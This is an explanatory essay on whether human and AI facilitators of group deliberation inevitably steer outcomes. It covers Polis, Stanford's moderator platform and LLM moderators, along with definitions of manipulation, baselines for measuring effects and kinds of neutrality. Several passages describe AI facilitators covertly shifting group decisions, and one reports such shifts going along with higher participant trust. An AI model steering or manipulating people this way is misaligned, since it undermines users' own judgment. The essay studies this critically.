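# Do decision-support systems inevitably steer the deliberations they claim only to facilitate?

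## What facilitators do, and which systems now do it

A facilitator is a person or computer system that runs a group's discussion without any right to decide its outcome. Councils hire facilitators for citizens' panels, and firms hire them for planning meetings. Since the 1980s, software has taken over parts of the job, and some of it now runs whole sessions without a human facilitator. Both kinds of facilitator are usually described as managing the discussion while the group makes the decision. Whether this description can be true is disputed.

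Suppose a town council asks twelve residents to spend one evening discussing how to divide a sum of money among a tax cut, help for homeless people and improvements to the library. Somebody must put a question to them, and "How should we divide the money?" is a different question from "Which of the three should get it?" Somebody must also choose which proposal the panel discusses first, and get a man who has spoken six times to give way to a woman who has not yet spoken. After an hour, somebody must summarise the discussion, perhaps by saying that most people favour a homeless shelter but worry about its running costs. Eventually somebody must announce that the panel has agreed, call a vote, or admit that it will not agree tonight. A facilitator can do all of this without offering an opinion on how to spend the money. If there is no facilitator, the residents do these jobs for one another,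 and the more confident ones probably do most of them.

### Process and content

The residents are deliberating, which means exchanging reasons in discussion before they make a decision or state a considered opinion. An opinion poll is not deliberation, because respondents need not hear anyone else's reasons. The claim "I only facilitate" rests on a distinction between the process of a deliberation and its content. Process is how the group works, including its turns, order, summaries and voting. Content is what the group discusses and decides. The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, a chapter of a 2026 report, relies on the same distinction when it describes a facilitator as someone who guides the process and does not "provide content or direct outcomes". The tasks it lists include keeping time, sharing out chances to speak, making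 sense of the discussion and helping participants reach consensus.

The rules for human moderators are similar. Anicker (2023), in *Deliberative Procedures as Social Technology*, points out that moderators have a great deal of control over the discussion. They may speak at any time and call on anyone, including people who have not asked to speak, while ordinary participants may do neither. But moderators have no official power over what the group concludes. They may not work towards a particular result or rule on whether a contribution is true or right.

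The distinction is real, since a facilitator can call on the next speaker without arguing for the library. But two tasks on the OECD's list, summarising and building consensus, fit it badly. Summarising is part of the process, but a summary also has content. A facilitator who tells the panel that it worries about running costs has said something about the shelter. Consensus is a kind of outcome, so a facilitator who keeps looking for common ground changes the discussion for a panel that would have been content to split seven to five. *Designing AI-Supported Focus Groups* (Wang and Dow, 2026) makes a similar observation about group interviews, where the moderator's choices about when to step in, how to summarise and which threads to follow can shape what people disclose and what the group treats as important.

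### Meeting software, Deliberative Polls and Polis

The first computer systems for this work came out of business schools and engineering departments. DeSanctis and Gallupe (1987), in *A Foundation for the Study of Group Decision Support Systems*, defined such a system as a combination of communication, computing and decision technologies that helps a group formulate and solve a problem. They described three levels of system, which differed in their degree of "intervention into the decision process". The founders of the field thus described their own tools as intervening in decisions. They expected research to move from simple menus of features that a group could choose from to rule-based software with which a group could follow a highly structured path.

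In the electronic meeting rooms that Dennis (1991) studied at the University of Arizona, participants typed at networked workstations, either instead of speaking or as well as speaking. The software let people contribute anonymously and at the same time, and it could impose a structure on the exchange. *Distributed Group Support Systems* (Hiltz, Dufner and colleagues, 1996) describes a system for groups whose members logged in from different places over days or weeks. One tool let a group build and revise a common list of options. Another let members vote on the list by choosing one option, saying yes or no to each, or giving each a rating or weight. A third let participants see other people's answers only after they had given their own.

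One of their experiments used a task much like the council panel's, in which students played a foundation's board and divided money among causes such as lower local taxes, help for the homeless and a better town library. The groups had five working days and no formal facilitator, but they had a suggested agenda that began with defining the problem, and the researchers had opened a discussion thread for each stage before anyone logged in. The researchers had therefore done much of a facilitator's job in advance, though they never joined the discussion.

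Griffith, Fuller and Northcraft (1998), in *Facilitator Influence in Group Support Systems*, called facilitation a paradox because facilitators should improve how a group decides without deciding for it, but the influence they need to do this changes what the group decides. They added that facilitators may bias a result unintentionally, and that some have agendas of their own.

Deliberative Polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin and his collaborators developed, starts from a different problem. Most people have little reason to study most public questions, so an ordinary poll often records opinions that people haven't thought about much. In a Deliberative Poll, the organisers first survey a random sample of the public. They then send the participants a briefing paper with arguments for and against each proposal, and bring them together in small moderated groups, which alternate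 with plenary sessions where experts answer the groups' questions. Afterwards the participants take the survey again. Many of these polls also have a control group that takes both surveys without attending the sessions. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll in which 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on automated decisions, with control groups of 273 and 67.

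The purpose, according to *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* (2025), is to estimate what the whole public would think if it could consider an issue under good conditions. The group need not reach a decision, so the moderator has no agreement to announce and one less temptation to steer the group. But the participants' opinions are themselves the result, so anything in the design that shifts those opinions also shifts the result.

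The briefing paper is part of that design, and participants receive it before any moderator speaks. For EuroPolis, a 2009 Deliberative Poll of 348 people from across the European Union, independent experts drafted the paper, and other experts and politicians from every group in the European Parliament commented on it over three rounds of revision. Anicker analysed the section on legal migration and found that 32 of its 33 arguments, for and against, were based on migration's costs, its economic benefits or the needs of the labour market. This is one scholar's reading of one document, and it doesn't show whether any participants changed their minds as a result. But it shows that a paper can balance arguments for and against migration and still define it as a mainly economic question before the discussion begins.

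Trained moderators are expensive, and Stanford University has built software to replace them. Stanford HAI's *A Moderator ChatBot for Civic Discourse* (2020) describes an early version, in which a chatbot with a calm, friendly voice opened a video discussion of the electoral college and participants pressed a button to ask to speak. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes the later design in more detail. Groups of about ten people meet by video. The software keeps a queue of speakers and gives each of them 45 seconds at a time. It nudges people who have said nothing, steps in when someone is uncivil, takes the group through the organisers' agenda of proposals with initial arguments on each side, and helps it choose two questions for the experts. It polls the members on whether they have discussed a proposal enough, a decision that belonged to the facilitator in the council panel.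 Because the software leaves this decision to the members, *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* calls the platform "AI-Assisted" and avoids saying that an AI facilitates.

Polis, an open-source tool for mapping opinion, replaces conversation with voting on short statements. Participants mark each statement "agree", "disagree" or neutral, and can add their own. The software then groups people into clusters by how they voted, and shows where the clusters disagree and which statements have support in all of them. Participants cannot reply directly to each other. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) defend this restriction in *Position*, arguing that replies invite personal attacks. In 2024 the Finnish innovation fund Sitra used Polis for a national consultation with more than 18,000 participants. No one chaired it in the ordinary sense, but the organisers wrote the "seed" statements that opened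 it.

### Language models in the chair

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns to predict the next word from large amounts of text, which enables it to read and write ordinary language. Developers usually then train it on human ratings. People score or compare its answers, a second model learns to predict their scores, and the developers adjust the LLM until its answers earn higher predicted scores. The raters' preferences therefore affect how the LLM writes, even if none of the raters was thinking about a public decision such as a council budget. A recommender system predicts which items a particular person will respond to, often from the past behaviour of that person and similar people, and shows those items first. In 2021 researchers tested software of this kind on Decide Madrid, the city's participation website. It suggested proposals that matched a user's interests,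 grouped citizens by interest and summarised the comments under each proposal. Like a human facilitator, such software orders the options, but it may give each resident a different order.

LLMs can do the jobs that earlier software mostly left to people, because those jobs consist of using language. They summarise what participants have said, ask follow-up questions, suggest politer wording, and in some systems, such as Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, draft a statement for the whole group to endorse. Wang and Dow classify the AI's possible roles by how much authority it has. It can be a backstage tool that only the human moderator sees, a co-host that speaks alongside the moderator, or a host that runs the session alone. They warn that even the backstage tool affects the discussion, because the follow-up questions it suggests to the moderator deepen some themes and let others fade.

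The fullest survey of actual use is the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), which collected 50 cases from 22 countries. The most common tools in these cases analyse citizens' written contributions, answer their questions or translate. Governments have mostly adopted AI for these purposes ad hoc or in pilot projects, and local governments have led adoption. The cases came from desk research, so they show which uses exist but not how common they are.

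Most of the tools the survey describes in face-to-face deliberations work in the background. In Deschutes County, Oregon, in late 2024, a panel of 30 residents spent two weekends discussing youth homelessness, while a platform from the non-profit Cortico transcribed the sessions and helped the human facilitators interpret them. In Derry, Northern Ireland, in April 2025, facilitators of a three-day community dialogue used a tool called Echo, which transcribed the conversations, identified topics and opinions, and drafted reports. The European Committee of the Regions tested a similar product at a workshop in 2024. The OECD's example of an AI acting as moderator comes from Chile, where 514 citizens discussed pensions and healthcare for three days in 2021 on the Stanford platform, whose automated moderator allocated speaking time.

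Washington, D.C., has gone further by using a language model to set the question and sum up, the two of the council panel's five jobs that deal most directly with content. The Stanford Daily's *HAI's Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025) reports that since March 2025 residents have used a platform called deliberation.io, in person and online, to discuss AI in schools. Participants first consider the topic alone, then talk with an AI agent that prompts reflection, and can see how everyone else's opinions are distributed. An AI moderator writes a consensus statement and the questions for the next round.

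José Ramón Enríquez, who leads the Washington project, is also the first author of the 2026 paper that defends Polis's ban on replies. In that paper, Enríquez and colleagues divide an online deliberation into four stages: gathering people's views, reflection, structured exchange and synthesis. They find uses for AI in all four, and maintain that it never judges or draws conclusions for the participants. They also distinguish AI that discovers agreement among things people have already said from AI that generates a statement of agreement, and they concede that the second kind risks taking over the group's own work. The Washington moderator looks like the second kind. A defender could fairly answer that its draft binds nobody and that residents can object to it in the next round, but the same moderator writes that round's questions.

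Practitioners have begun to worry about a milder version of this. DemocracyNext, a think tank that works on citizens' assemblies, warned in 2026 against giving transcripts to a language model and presenting its summary to the group as "what you said". It reports that practitioners compare the effect to a layer of plastic wrap between people and their own conclusions. But it approves of machine summaries used as first drafts and reviewed by a human facilitator.

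Whether a person or program that claims only to help a discussion along inevitably steers it depends on whether "steering" requires a favourite, a consistent direction, some concealment or only a difference in the result. Until that is clear, people who answer yes and people who answer no can both be right. Those who say yes often mean that the twelve residents might well have divided the money differently under another chair, which is hard to deny, while those who say no often mean that the chair had no favourite among the three proposals, which may be true of the same meeting. A chair with no favourite can still help the library every time by always taking it first, and a program that does the same will help the library in every town that installs it.

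## Influence, steering, manipulation and four kinds of neutrality

A facilitator influences a group if its presence or conduct makes any difference to what the group decides or what its members believe. By this standard, nearly every facilitator has influence. Steering is influence that pushes outcomes in a particular direction, whether or not anyone intends it. Suppose the twelve residents dividing the council's money tend to give a little more to whichever proposal they discuss first. A chair who draws lots for the order changes the result on most evenings, but over many evenings she helps the tax cut, the shelter and the library equally, so she has influence but does not steer. A chair who always starts with the library does steer, even if the library loses on a given night. Whether a chair steers depends on how she runs meetings in general, so one surprising result is poor evidence of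 steering.

The chair who starts with the library may do so only because it is at the top of her notes. Steering is aimed when it happens because a person or an optimised system was seeking that direction, and in that case she was not. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* lists "steering users with an agenda" among the things its models should avoid. This rules out only aimed steering, so a model with a habit like hers would not break the rule.

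Aimed steering can be open. A chair might begin by telling the residents that the council hopes they will choose the library and that she intends to argue for it. She would be a poor facilitator, but she would not be deceiving anyone. Steering is hidden when nobody tells the affected people about it and they do not notice it. This can happen without any aim. For example, a clerk might type the proposals into the meeting software in no special order, and the one at the top might do better in every meeting without anyone, including the clerk, noticing the pattern.

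A chair can have no preferred outcome and still know how their habits affect the result. Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, compare two cafeteria managers. Carolyn can predict what customers will choose under every possible layout of the food, while Bill knows the effect of only one. Both control the layout, but only Carolyn always controls its effects, because that also requires being able to predict them. Ivanković and Moles argue that where effects are this predictable, it makes little moral difference whether she intends an effect or merely foresees it. A chair who has read that going first helps a proposal, and still starts with the library out of habit, isn't trying to favour it. But having no favourite is a much weaker defence for that chair than for one who didn't know about the effect.

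Software has no intentions in the ordinary sense, so its aims need a different test. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, count a system as intending an effect if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective, which doesn't imply that it has a mind. They distinguish this from having an incentive to influence people, which a system has if doing so would raise its score in training, though it may never have learned how. One test of intent they discuss is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts in a way that keeps its influence. If programmers stop a facilitator from putting the library first, and it starts giving the library longer summaries instead, it is probably aiming to favour the library. If the library's advantage disappears along with the order, the advantage was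 probably a by-product. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses intent in a similar way, to separate incidental manipulation from a systematic pattern that serves an outcome. A pattern alone isn't enough to show intent, though, since the clerk's list also helps the same proposal every time.

### Manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most definitions into influence that bypasses or undermines reason, trickery, and pressure that falls short of coercion, and notes that some philosophers doubt any definition could cover all the cases. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's influential account defines manipulation as intentional hidden influence. On this account, the clerk's list is hidden steering but not manipulation, because the clerk did not intend to influence anyone.

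Carroll and colleagues also think that manipulation probably has to be covert. They class influence that people know about as persuasion if people accept it and coercion if they do not. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people commonly count nagging and guilt trips as manipulation, and both are hard to miss. Suppose the chair of a residents' panel sighs that the families sleeping in their cars will read about tonight's vote. She hides nothing, and the residents remain free to choose the tax cut, so her remark looks manipulative but not coercive. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) takes the safer position that manipulation is often covert, without making covertness necessary or sufficient.

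Manipulation doesn't need falsehoods either. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can tell her about recent crashes that really happened. Parmer (2023) goes further in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, arguing that people can reason well while being nudged, and that a designer can rely on their good reasoning to bring them to the designer's own ends. A summary could steer the council panel this way by leaving out the library's running costs, even if every sentence in it were true.

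The philosopher Michael Klenk's account of manipulation fits facilitators best because it does not depend on secrecy, lies or malice. On his view, manipulators use whatever method works and don't care whether it shows people any reason to do what the manipulator wants. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) applies this view to software by examining the purpose of a means of influence. One of its examples is an AI-made campaign advertisement whose makers choose pictures of foreign-looking people because they expect the pictures to stir up xenophobia. By this test the sighing chair manipulates the panel, but the clerk does not, because he didn't choose the order to influence anyone. Honest advocates also choose arguments that work. The difference is probably that they would drop an effective argument if they realised it was a bad reason.

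Carroll and colleagues object to counting all intentional influence as manipulation, a simpler definition that some researchers have proposed for AI. They argue that software ordering maths exercises to help pupils learn would then be manipulating them, even those who had asked for its help.

### Measuring the push

Steering is easier to pin down than manipulation, because a subtraction can express it. Let an option's share be the part of the money that a group gives it or, where each group must pick a single option, the proportion of groups that pick it. Then:

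*effect on option k = expected share of k under the facilitator − expected share of k under the baseline*

"Expected" means the average over many groups of the same kind, and the baseline is the situation we compare the facilitated discussion with. If panels give the library 30% of the money without a facilitator and 36% with one, the facilitator's effect on the library is +6 points. The shares add up to 100%, so the tax cut and the shelter together lose 6 points.

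Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) made comparisons of this kind in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*. They found that AI facilitators moved some charities' shares of a donation by up to 5.5 points without significantly improving agreement within the groups. Researchers who measured only agreement would have missed the shift.

Average shares can hide influence too. Suppose a hundred panels would each give the shelter 40% if left alone. A facilitator whose summaries exaggerate whatever the first speaker said pushes fifty panels up to 50% and the other fifty down to 30%. The average is still 40%, so the average effect on the shelter is zero, although the facilitator has moved every panel's decision by 10 points. If chance determines who speaks first, this is influence without steering. But suppose the panels that went up were all in rich districts and those that went down were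 all in poor ones. Then the facilitator is steering the two groups in opposite directions, and an analyst will see this only by calculating the effect separately for each group.

In this example the spread of the results would reveal that something had changed the panels' decisions, because panels that would all have chosen 40% now differ by 20 points. Real panels, however, would differ even without a facilitator. If half of them would have given the shelter 30% and half 50%, a facilitator could move every low panel up to 50% and every high one down to 30% without changing the average or the spread. A comparison of final results could not show that every panel had changed its decision by 20 points, because nobody can run the same panel twice, once with the facilitator and once without. Researchers would need to predict how each panel would have decided without the facilitator, such as by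 asking its members to divide the money privately before they talk.

### Compared with what?

All these figures depend on the baseline. Suppose panels give the library 30% of the money with no facilitator, 36% when Ann chairs, 40% when Bob chairs, and 45% in an ideal discussion where everyone knows all the relevant facts. Ann steers panels 6 points towards the library compared with no facilitator, but 4 points away from it compared with Bob and 9 points away compared with the ideal. All three comparisons are correct, so a critic could accuse Ann of bias in either direction by choosing the baseline.

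A real experiment shows how far apart the verdicts can be. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked groups of five to decide which of three fictional cities should host a sporting event. They used a hidden profile task, in which a group can find the best option only if its members pool facts that each holds privately. One city, Eldoron, was the best choice given all the facts, but each member's own facts made a rival look better. Eldoron won in 31% of the groups with no facilitator, 30% of those with an untrained human facilitator and 23% of those with an LLM facilitator, OpenAI's GPT-4o. The LLM's effect on Eldoron's win rate was therefore −8 percentage points compared with no facilitator and −7 compared with a human, though differences this small could easily be chance. Groups that pooled every fact and counted the pros and cons would always have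 chosen Eldoron, so compared with that ideal the figure is −77. But the groups with no facilitator fell 69 points short of the same ideal, a shortfall the LLM could not have caused.

The most talkative members of a group already influence it when nobody chairs, so an unfacilitated group is not a neutral baseline. Every member contributed at least one new fact in only 39% of Alsobay and colleagues' unfacilitated groups, against 61% of the groups with the LLM. If the two loudest residents on the council panel are keen library users, the panel's unfacilitated decision will already lean towards the library. Measured against that decision, a facilitator who gets the other ten to speak will appear to steer the panel against the library.

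Recommender systems raise the same difficulty. To say how a recommender has changed its users, we have to specify what they would have seen without it. Carroll and colleagues list several candidates: random items, the newest items first, a competitor's recommendations, or no platform at all. Whichever we choose, users might have become more polarised without the system, and it is not obvious that a designer should treat that polarisation as the natural course of events.

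Participants' opinions before the discussion are an even worse baseline, because using them would count everything participants learn from one another as the facilitator's influence. The control groups in Deliberative Polls solve only part of this problem, because comparing participants with them measures the combined effect of the briefing paper, the experts, the other participants and the moderator.

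Using an ideal discussion as the baseline avoids these troubles, but someone has to define the ideal, and people who disagree about the library may disagree about that too. The sensible baseline depends on the purpose of the comparison. A council considering facilitation software should compare it with whatever it would use otherwise, perhaps a human chair or an unchaired meeting. A resident who suspects that Ann cheated him should compare her with other competent chairs.

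### Neutral in aim, treatment, effect or appearance

Facilitators accused of steering usually reply that they were neutral. Patten (2012), in *Liberal Neutrality*, distinguishes three things this could mean. He is writing about how states should treat their citizens' different ideas of a good life, but his distinctions apply to meetings with little change. A facilitator is neutral in aim if it does nothing for the sake of making a particular option more or less successful. It is neutral in treatment if it applies the same rules to every person and option. It is neutral in effect if it makes no option more or less successful "relative to an appropriate baseline", so judging neutrality of effect involves all the problems of choosing a baseline. Meetings also need a fourth kind, neutrality in appearance, which a facilitator has if the participants see it as fair.

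Patten thinks neutrality of aim is too easy to achieve. A government might give the majority's church official status purely to make the state more respected, with no opinion on whether its religion is true. The policy would be neutral in aim, but few people would call it neutral. He also thinks neutrality of effect is too hard to achieve, because even laws that protect basic freedoms make unpopular ways of life harder to keep going. He prefers neutrality of treatment, and explains it with a philanthropist who has two worthy projects to support. She could give them equal sums, or whatever sums would make them equally successful. Giving equal sums is neutral treatment, even if one project then does much better. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), the philosopher John Rawls held that neutrality of procedure, aim and effect could not all be achieved together, and that neutrality of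 effect was impossible.

Neutrality of treatment also has a practical advantage, because rules of conduct are easier to check than intentions or consequences. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, point out that nobody can fully discern a decision-maker's intentions and that consequences are uncertain. The instructions for the AI in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) forbid it to argue for or against the policy under discussion, to praise or criticise the user's stance, or to try to make the user less extreme. Anyone with a transcript could check the first two rules fairly well. The third is harder to verify because it is a rule about the AI's aim. None of the three guarantees anything about the AI's effect on the user.

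Fisher and colleagues also argue that doing nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. Mulcahy (2001), in *The possibilities and desirability of mediator neutrality*, similarly worried that a standard of neutrality in community mediation might make matters worse instead of producing a fair process and outcome. Some designers therefore treat arguments unequally on purpose. The platform in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) sometimes nudges people to speak by showing them the arguments that the group has discussed least. It does not select these arguments by which side they support, but in a group that supports the tax cut, they will probably be arguments against it.

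A system can appear more neutral than it is. Parisi and colleagues found that participants trusted the process more in the conditions where the AI had shifted the money. Wang and Dow warn that backstage tools can seem unobtrusive even though they influence the discussion.

### Hard cases

Seven of the twelve residents favour the shelter when the chair asks a woman who has said nothing all evening what she thinks. The woman reports that the building intended for the shelter has failed its fire inspection. Three people change their minds and the shelter loses. The chair is neutral in aim, since she had no idea what the woman would say. She is also neutral in treatment if her rule is to invite anyone who hasn't spoken, even though only this woman benefited from it. But her question decided this vote. Whether she steers depends on what silent people usually know and think. If their facts favour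 the shelter as often as the library or the tax cut, the reversals cancel out over many panels. If poorer residents speak less and are more likely to want a shelter, inviting silent people will repeatedly help the shelter compared with having no facilitator, but will only remove a bias compared with a discussion in which everyone speaks.

Inviting a member to speak does not necessarily change the group's decision. In Alsobay and colleagues' experiment, the LLM addressed a member directly in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators. The LLM's groups shared more facts, but their decisions were not significantly different.

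Reading the options out alphabetically applies the same rule to each and involves no favourite, but it can still steer a panel. "Homeless shelter" comes before "library" and "tax cut", so if going first helps, the shelter has an advantage with every panel. If the council's clerk had written "shelter for homeless people", the library would have had the advantage instead. A chair who knew that going first was worth 6 points could compensate by giving the other two proposals extra time. She might achieve neutrality of effect, but she would be treating the proposals unequally, and her purpose would be to make two of them more successful, which violates neutrality of aim. Drawing lots is better because it keeps the aim and the treatment neutral and favours no proposal on average, although it still influences the result each evening.

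The hardest case is one in which five people want the tax cut, one wants the library, and they have thirty minutes to talk. Equal time for each person gives the tax cut twenty-five minutes and the library five. Equal time for each position gives the library's only supporter fifteen minutes and each of the others three. Both rules treat everyone the same. Patten has a similar example, in which a town lets any group book a field for the sport of its choice. The rule is equal, but only a handful of people want to play cricket, so they never get a game, while the softball players do. Equal time for positions would help the library's supporter, but Fisher and colleagues warn that giving opposing views equal space can make a weak one look as credible as a strong one. Neutrality of effect cannot settle the matter until somebody chooses a baseline, and each rule would make a plausible one. Neutrality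 of appearance cannot settle it either, because the five will probably think it unfair that one person may speak for as long as all of them together, and the one will probably object to having five minutes against twenty-five. A chair with no favourite could adopt either rule, and her choice might decide the vote.

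## The argument that no way of presenting a choice is neutral

A chair with thirty minutes to share among six speakers has to adopt some rule, and every rule open to her helps somebody. From cases like this it is a short step to the claim that facilitators cannot help steering. Written out, the argument runs:

1. A facilitator has to select, order and word the things a group considers.
2. Different selections, orders and wordings lead to different decisions.
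3. No selection, order or wording is the neutral one.
4. Therefore every facilitator steers.

The first premise is hard to deny. Even a chair who asks the panel which proposal to discuss first has chosen to ask, and the residents who answer quickest will probably set the order.

If different presentations lead to different decisions, then facilitators influence decisions. It does not follow that they steer, since a chair who draws lots for the order of the options fits the first two premises but favours no option in the long run. The argument also needs the premise that facilitators present options in some regular way. Most of them probably do, since people have habits and software has settings. Even with that premise, the argument proves only that facilitators steer, perhaps by accident. Someone who hears "every facilitator steers" is likely to picture a chair who wants a particular outcome,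 but none of the premises is about what the chair wants.

Whether the third premise is true depends on the kind of neutrality. If going first helps, no order has a neutral effect on any single evening's outcome. But the premise is false for neutrality of aim and of treatment, since drawing lots for the order preserves both.

### The cafeteria

The best-known version of the argument is in *Libertarian Paternalism* (2003), where the economist Thaler and the legal scholar Sunstein imagine the director of a company cafeteria who discovers that the order of the food affects what people choose. She could arrange the food in the way she thinks best for her customers, at random, or maliciously, to make them as obese as possible. They call the first strategy paternalistic and doubt that anyone would advocate either of the others.

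In a longer article, *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, Sunstein and Thaler (2003) add a fourth strategy, which is to give customers whatever they would have chosen on their own. They think this is harder than it sounds, because if the order of the dishes changes what people pick, there may be no earlier preference for the director to follow. In their medical example, patients are far more likely to agree to a risky procedure when told that 90% of those who have it are alive after five years than when told that 10% are dead, and doctors are vulnerable to the same effect. On a council panel, residents who have never thought about a homeless shelter likewise have no settled view of it, so a chair cannot simply present the proposals as the residents already see them.

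Thaler and Sunstein's strongest evidence concerns defaults, meaning what happens to people who do nothing. In one study, initial enrolment in a retirement savings plan rose from 49% to 86% when American employers enrolled new staff automatically and let them opt out. Thaler and Sunstein argue that requiring every employee to answer yes or no, which an employer might do to avoid choosing a default, also affects enrolment: it produces more than asking people to sign up and less than enrolling them automatically. Likewise, a chair who asks a panel to set its own agenda has still chosen a procedure that has its own effect.

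Sunstein later extended the argument to shops, menus and websites. In *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction* (2015), he points out that people are more likely to choose a television station numbered 2 or 3 than one numbered 150 or 200, although switching takes almost no effort. He concludes that choice architecture "cannot be wished away". In *The Ethics of Nudging* (2015), published on Verfassungsblog, he makes the same claim about nudges, which are features of choice architecture that steer people predictably but leave them free to choose otherwise. He writes that a government is nudging "even if it does not want to do so".

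These texts move from influencing a choice to aiming to influence it without marking the change. Thaler and Sunstein first define a policy as paternalistic by its purpose, if someone selects it "with the goal of influencing" people's choices for their own good. Two pages later they call paternalism often unavoidable "in the form of effects on individual choices". A director who arranges the food at random affects choices without having that goal, so she is a paternalist under the second description but not the first. Sunstein's claim about governments has the same weakness if a nudge is something a person does in order to steer. He also concedes that choice architects can aspire to "important kinds of neutrality", including neutrality across political views. This concession matters little to a defence of healthier lunches, but such neutrality is most of what a council's facilitator claims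 to offer.

### Shaping choices on purpose

Critics of nudging mostly accept that influence is unavoidable but deny that deliberate shaping is unavoidable. Collins (2018), in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, quotes the philosophers Hausman and Welch, who agree that wording, inertia and short-sightedness will affect people's choices whether or not anybody nudges them. They say that shaping must be permissible where it is unavoidable. But they hold that "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another", even when an accidental arrangement would have influenced people just as strongly. They draw a comparison with persuasion, where a speaker who offers good arguments may in fact win people over with her smile. They still see a huge difference in aim between her and someone who sets out to exploit listeners' inattention.

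According to Ivanković and Moles, the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff made a similar reply in 2012, arguing that a government that decides it should not try to improve people's welfare through the design of choices is not acting paternalistically, whatever effects its designs have. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff (2015), in *From Libertarian Paternalism to Nudging*, reserve the word "nudge" for interventions that aim to steer. On that definition, nudging is sometimes avoidable even though choice architecture is not. They add that some presentations can be made neutral. A doctor, for instance, could give the patient both figures, 90% alive and 10% dead. Where no neutral presentation exists, they argue, its absence alone does not determine which way the designer should push.

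A designer can also decide for reasons unrelated to behaviour. Grill (2014), in *Expanding the Nudge*, imagines an official who plans a park by cost and appearance alone, "the most beauty for the buck". Open lawns may still encourage sport, and the official may foresee this, but it plays no part in the decision. A chair who takes proposals in the order the council received them does much the same.

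Grill does not think it is wrong to intend to influence people. Nobody objects to a warning sign at a power station because its makers wanted to keep people away. He thinks it may be wrong to influence people with an aim that is not one's legitimate concern. This makes the cafeteria a poor model for a meeting. The director of a school cafeteria may reasonably care what the children eat, but a facilitator has no right to decide the outcome of a meeting. Her job includes getting everyone heard and finishing on time, but not helping the shelter to win. Thaler and Sunstein advise people who cannot avoid influencing others to use that influence to make them better off, but this advice does not apply to a facilitator, because the outcome is not hers to decide. The random arrangement that they expected nobody to advocate is sensible for someone chairing a meeting.

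### Carolyn, Bill and James

Ivanković and Moles think the critics are partly right, and they begin by setting aside three of the claims made by the argument's defenders. Paternalism is not inevitable, because the cafeteria manager could arrange the food to maximise profit. Nudging is not inevitable either, because a nudge has to be easy to resist, and she could put the desserts so far away that fetching one is a nuisance. People's surroundings will always influence their choices in some way, but Ivanković and Moles call this trivial. Both sides accept it, and it does not settle whether anyone should design those surroundings with behaviour in mind.

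Ivanković and Moles themselves argue that whether a customer can fairly complain of manipulation depends on what the manager knows. Carolyn, a cafeteria manager, can predict what customers will choose under every layout. An angry customer who has read about cafeteria design accuses her of manipulating him. She replies that she had to pick some layout, and that she knew roughly what each would lead people to eat, including the one she would have got by doing nothing. Bill, the other manager, knows the effect of only one layout. If he uses it, Ivanković and Moles think the customer does have a legitimate complaint, because Bill could have chosen not to act on what he knew.

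Then protesters get Carolyn sacked. The remaining staff, who know nothing about behaviour, happen to put the food in nearly the same places. Their new manager, James, is as expert as Carolyn, sees what the layout will do and is happy to leave it alone. Ivanković and Moles find no moral difference between James leaving the layout alone and Carolyn arranging hers, so the customer has just as much to complain about as before.

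They draw a revised inevitability argument from these cases. Anyone who can reliably predict the results of every available arrangement, including the existing one, cannot avoid taking control of those results, and it then matters little whether they change the arrangement or leave it. The argument does not favour healthy food over profit, so the customer may still object that Carolyn is promoting the wrong dishes, but not that she chose a layout with its effects in mind.

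The standard of prediction is fairly low. Carolyn may make occasional mistakes, and she need not know what any particular customer will eat, just as a casino can count on its takings without knowing who will stay at the roulette table. But she must have a fair idea of the effects of all her options. In a footnote, Ivanković and Moles describe Bridget, who can predict the effects of many layouts but not all, and they say that control is not inevitable for her. The standard is easier to meet with few options. A prison warden who has only green and red paint, and knows that green calms prisoners and red provokes them, needs no wider expertise.

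### A chair who has read the records

Suppose the records of several hundred council panels show that a proposal gets four percentage points more of the money when it is discussed first than it does on average over all orders, and four points less when it is discussed last. Three proposals can be put in only six orders, so a chair who has read the records can predict the effect of each order. For this decision, she is in Carolyn's position. If she starts with the library proposal because the agenda she inherited did, she is in James's position, and she cannot justify the order by saying that she left it as she found it.

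Her summaries differ from the agenda because there is no limit to what she could say in them. She may know that mentioning the running costs hurts the shelter, but not know what effect a dozen other remarks would have. So she can be in Carolyn's position when she sets the agenda and in Bridget's when she sums up. The revised argument has to be applied to each decision separately, and most decisions made during a live conversation will probably fall outside it.

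If the chair didn't read the records, she would have no control over the effects in Ivanković and Moles's sense, but the library would still get its four points every time she put it first. Her ignorance may excuse her, but it wouldn't help the people who wanted the tax cut. It is also hard to maintain. Ivanković and Moles doubt that employers could keep people with behavioural knowledge out of such jobs as that knowledge spreads, and Grill thinks that a rule telling designers to ignore behavioural effects would be difficult to monitor. A chair who has run thirty panels will have noticed some of these effects without reading the research. And if a council hired only chairs who were unaware of them, nobody in the room would be able to spot the library's advantage.

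Drawing lots works better. Each proposal then has a one in three chance of each position, so its expected gain from the order is

*(4 + 0 − 4) ÷ 3 = 0 points.*

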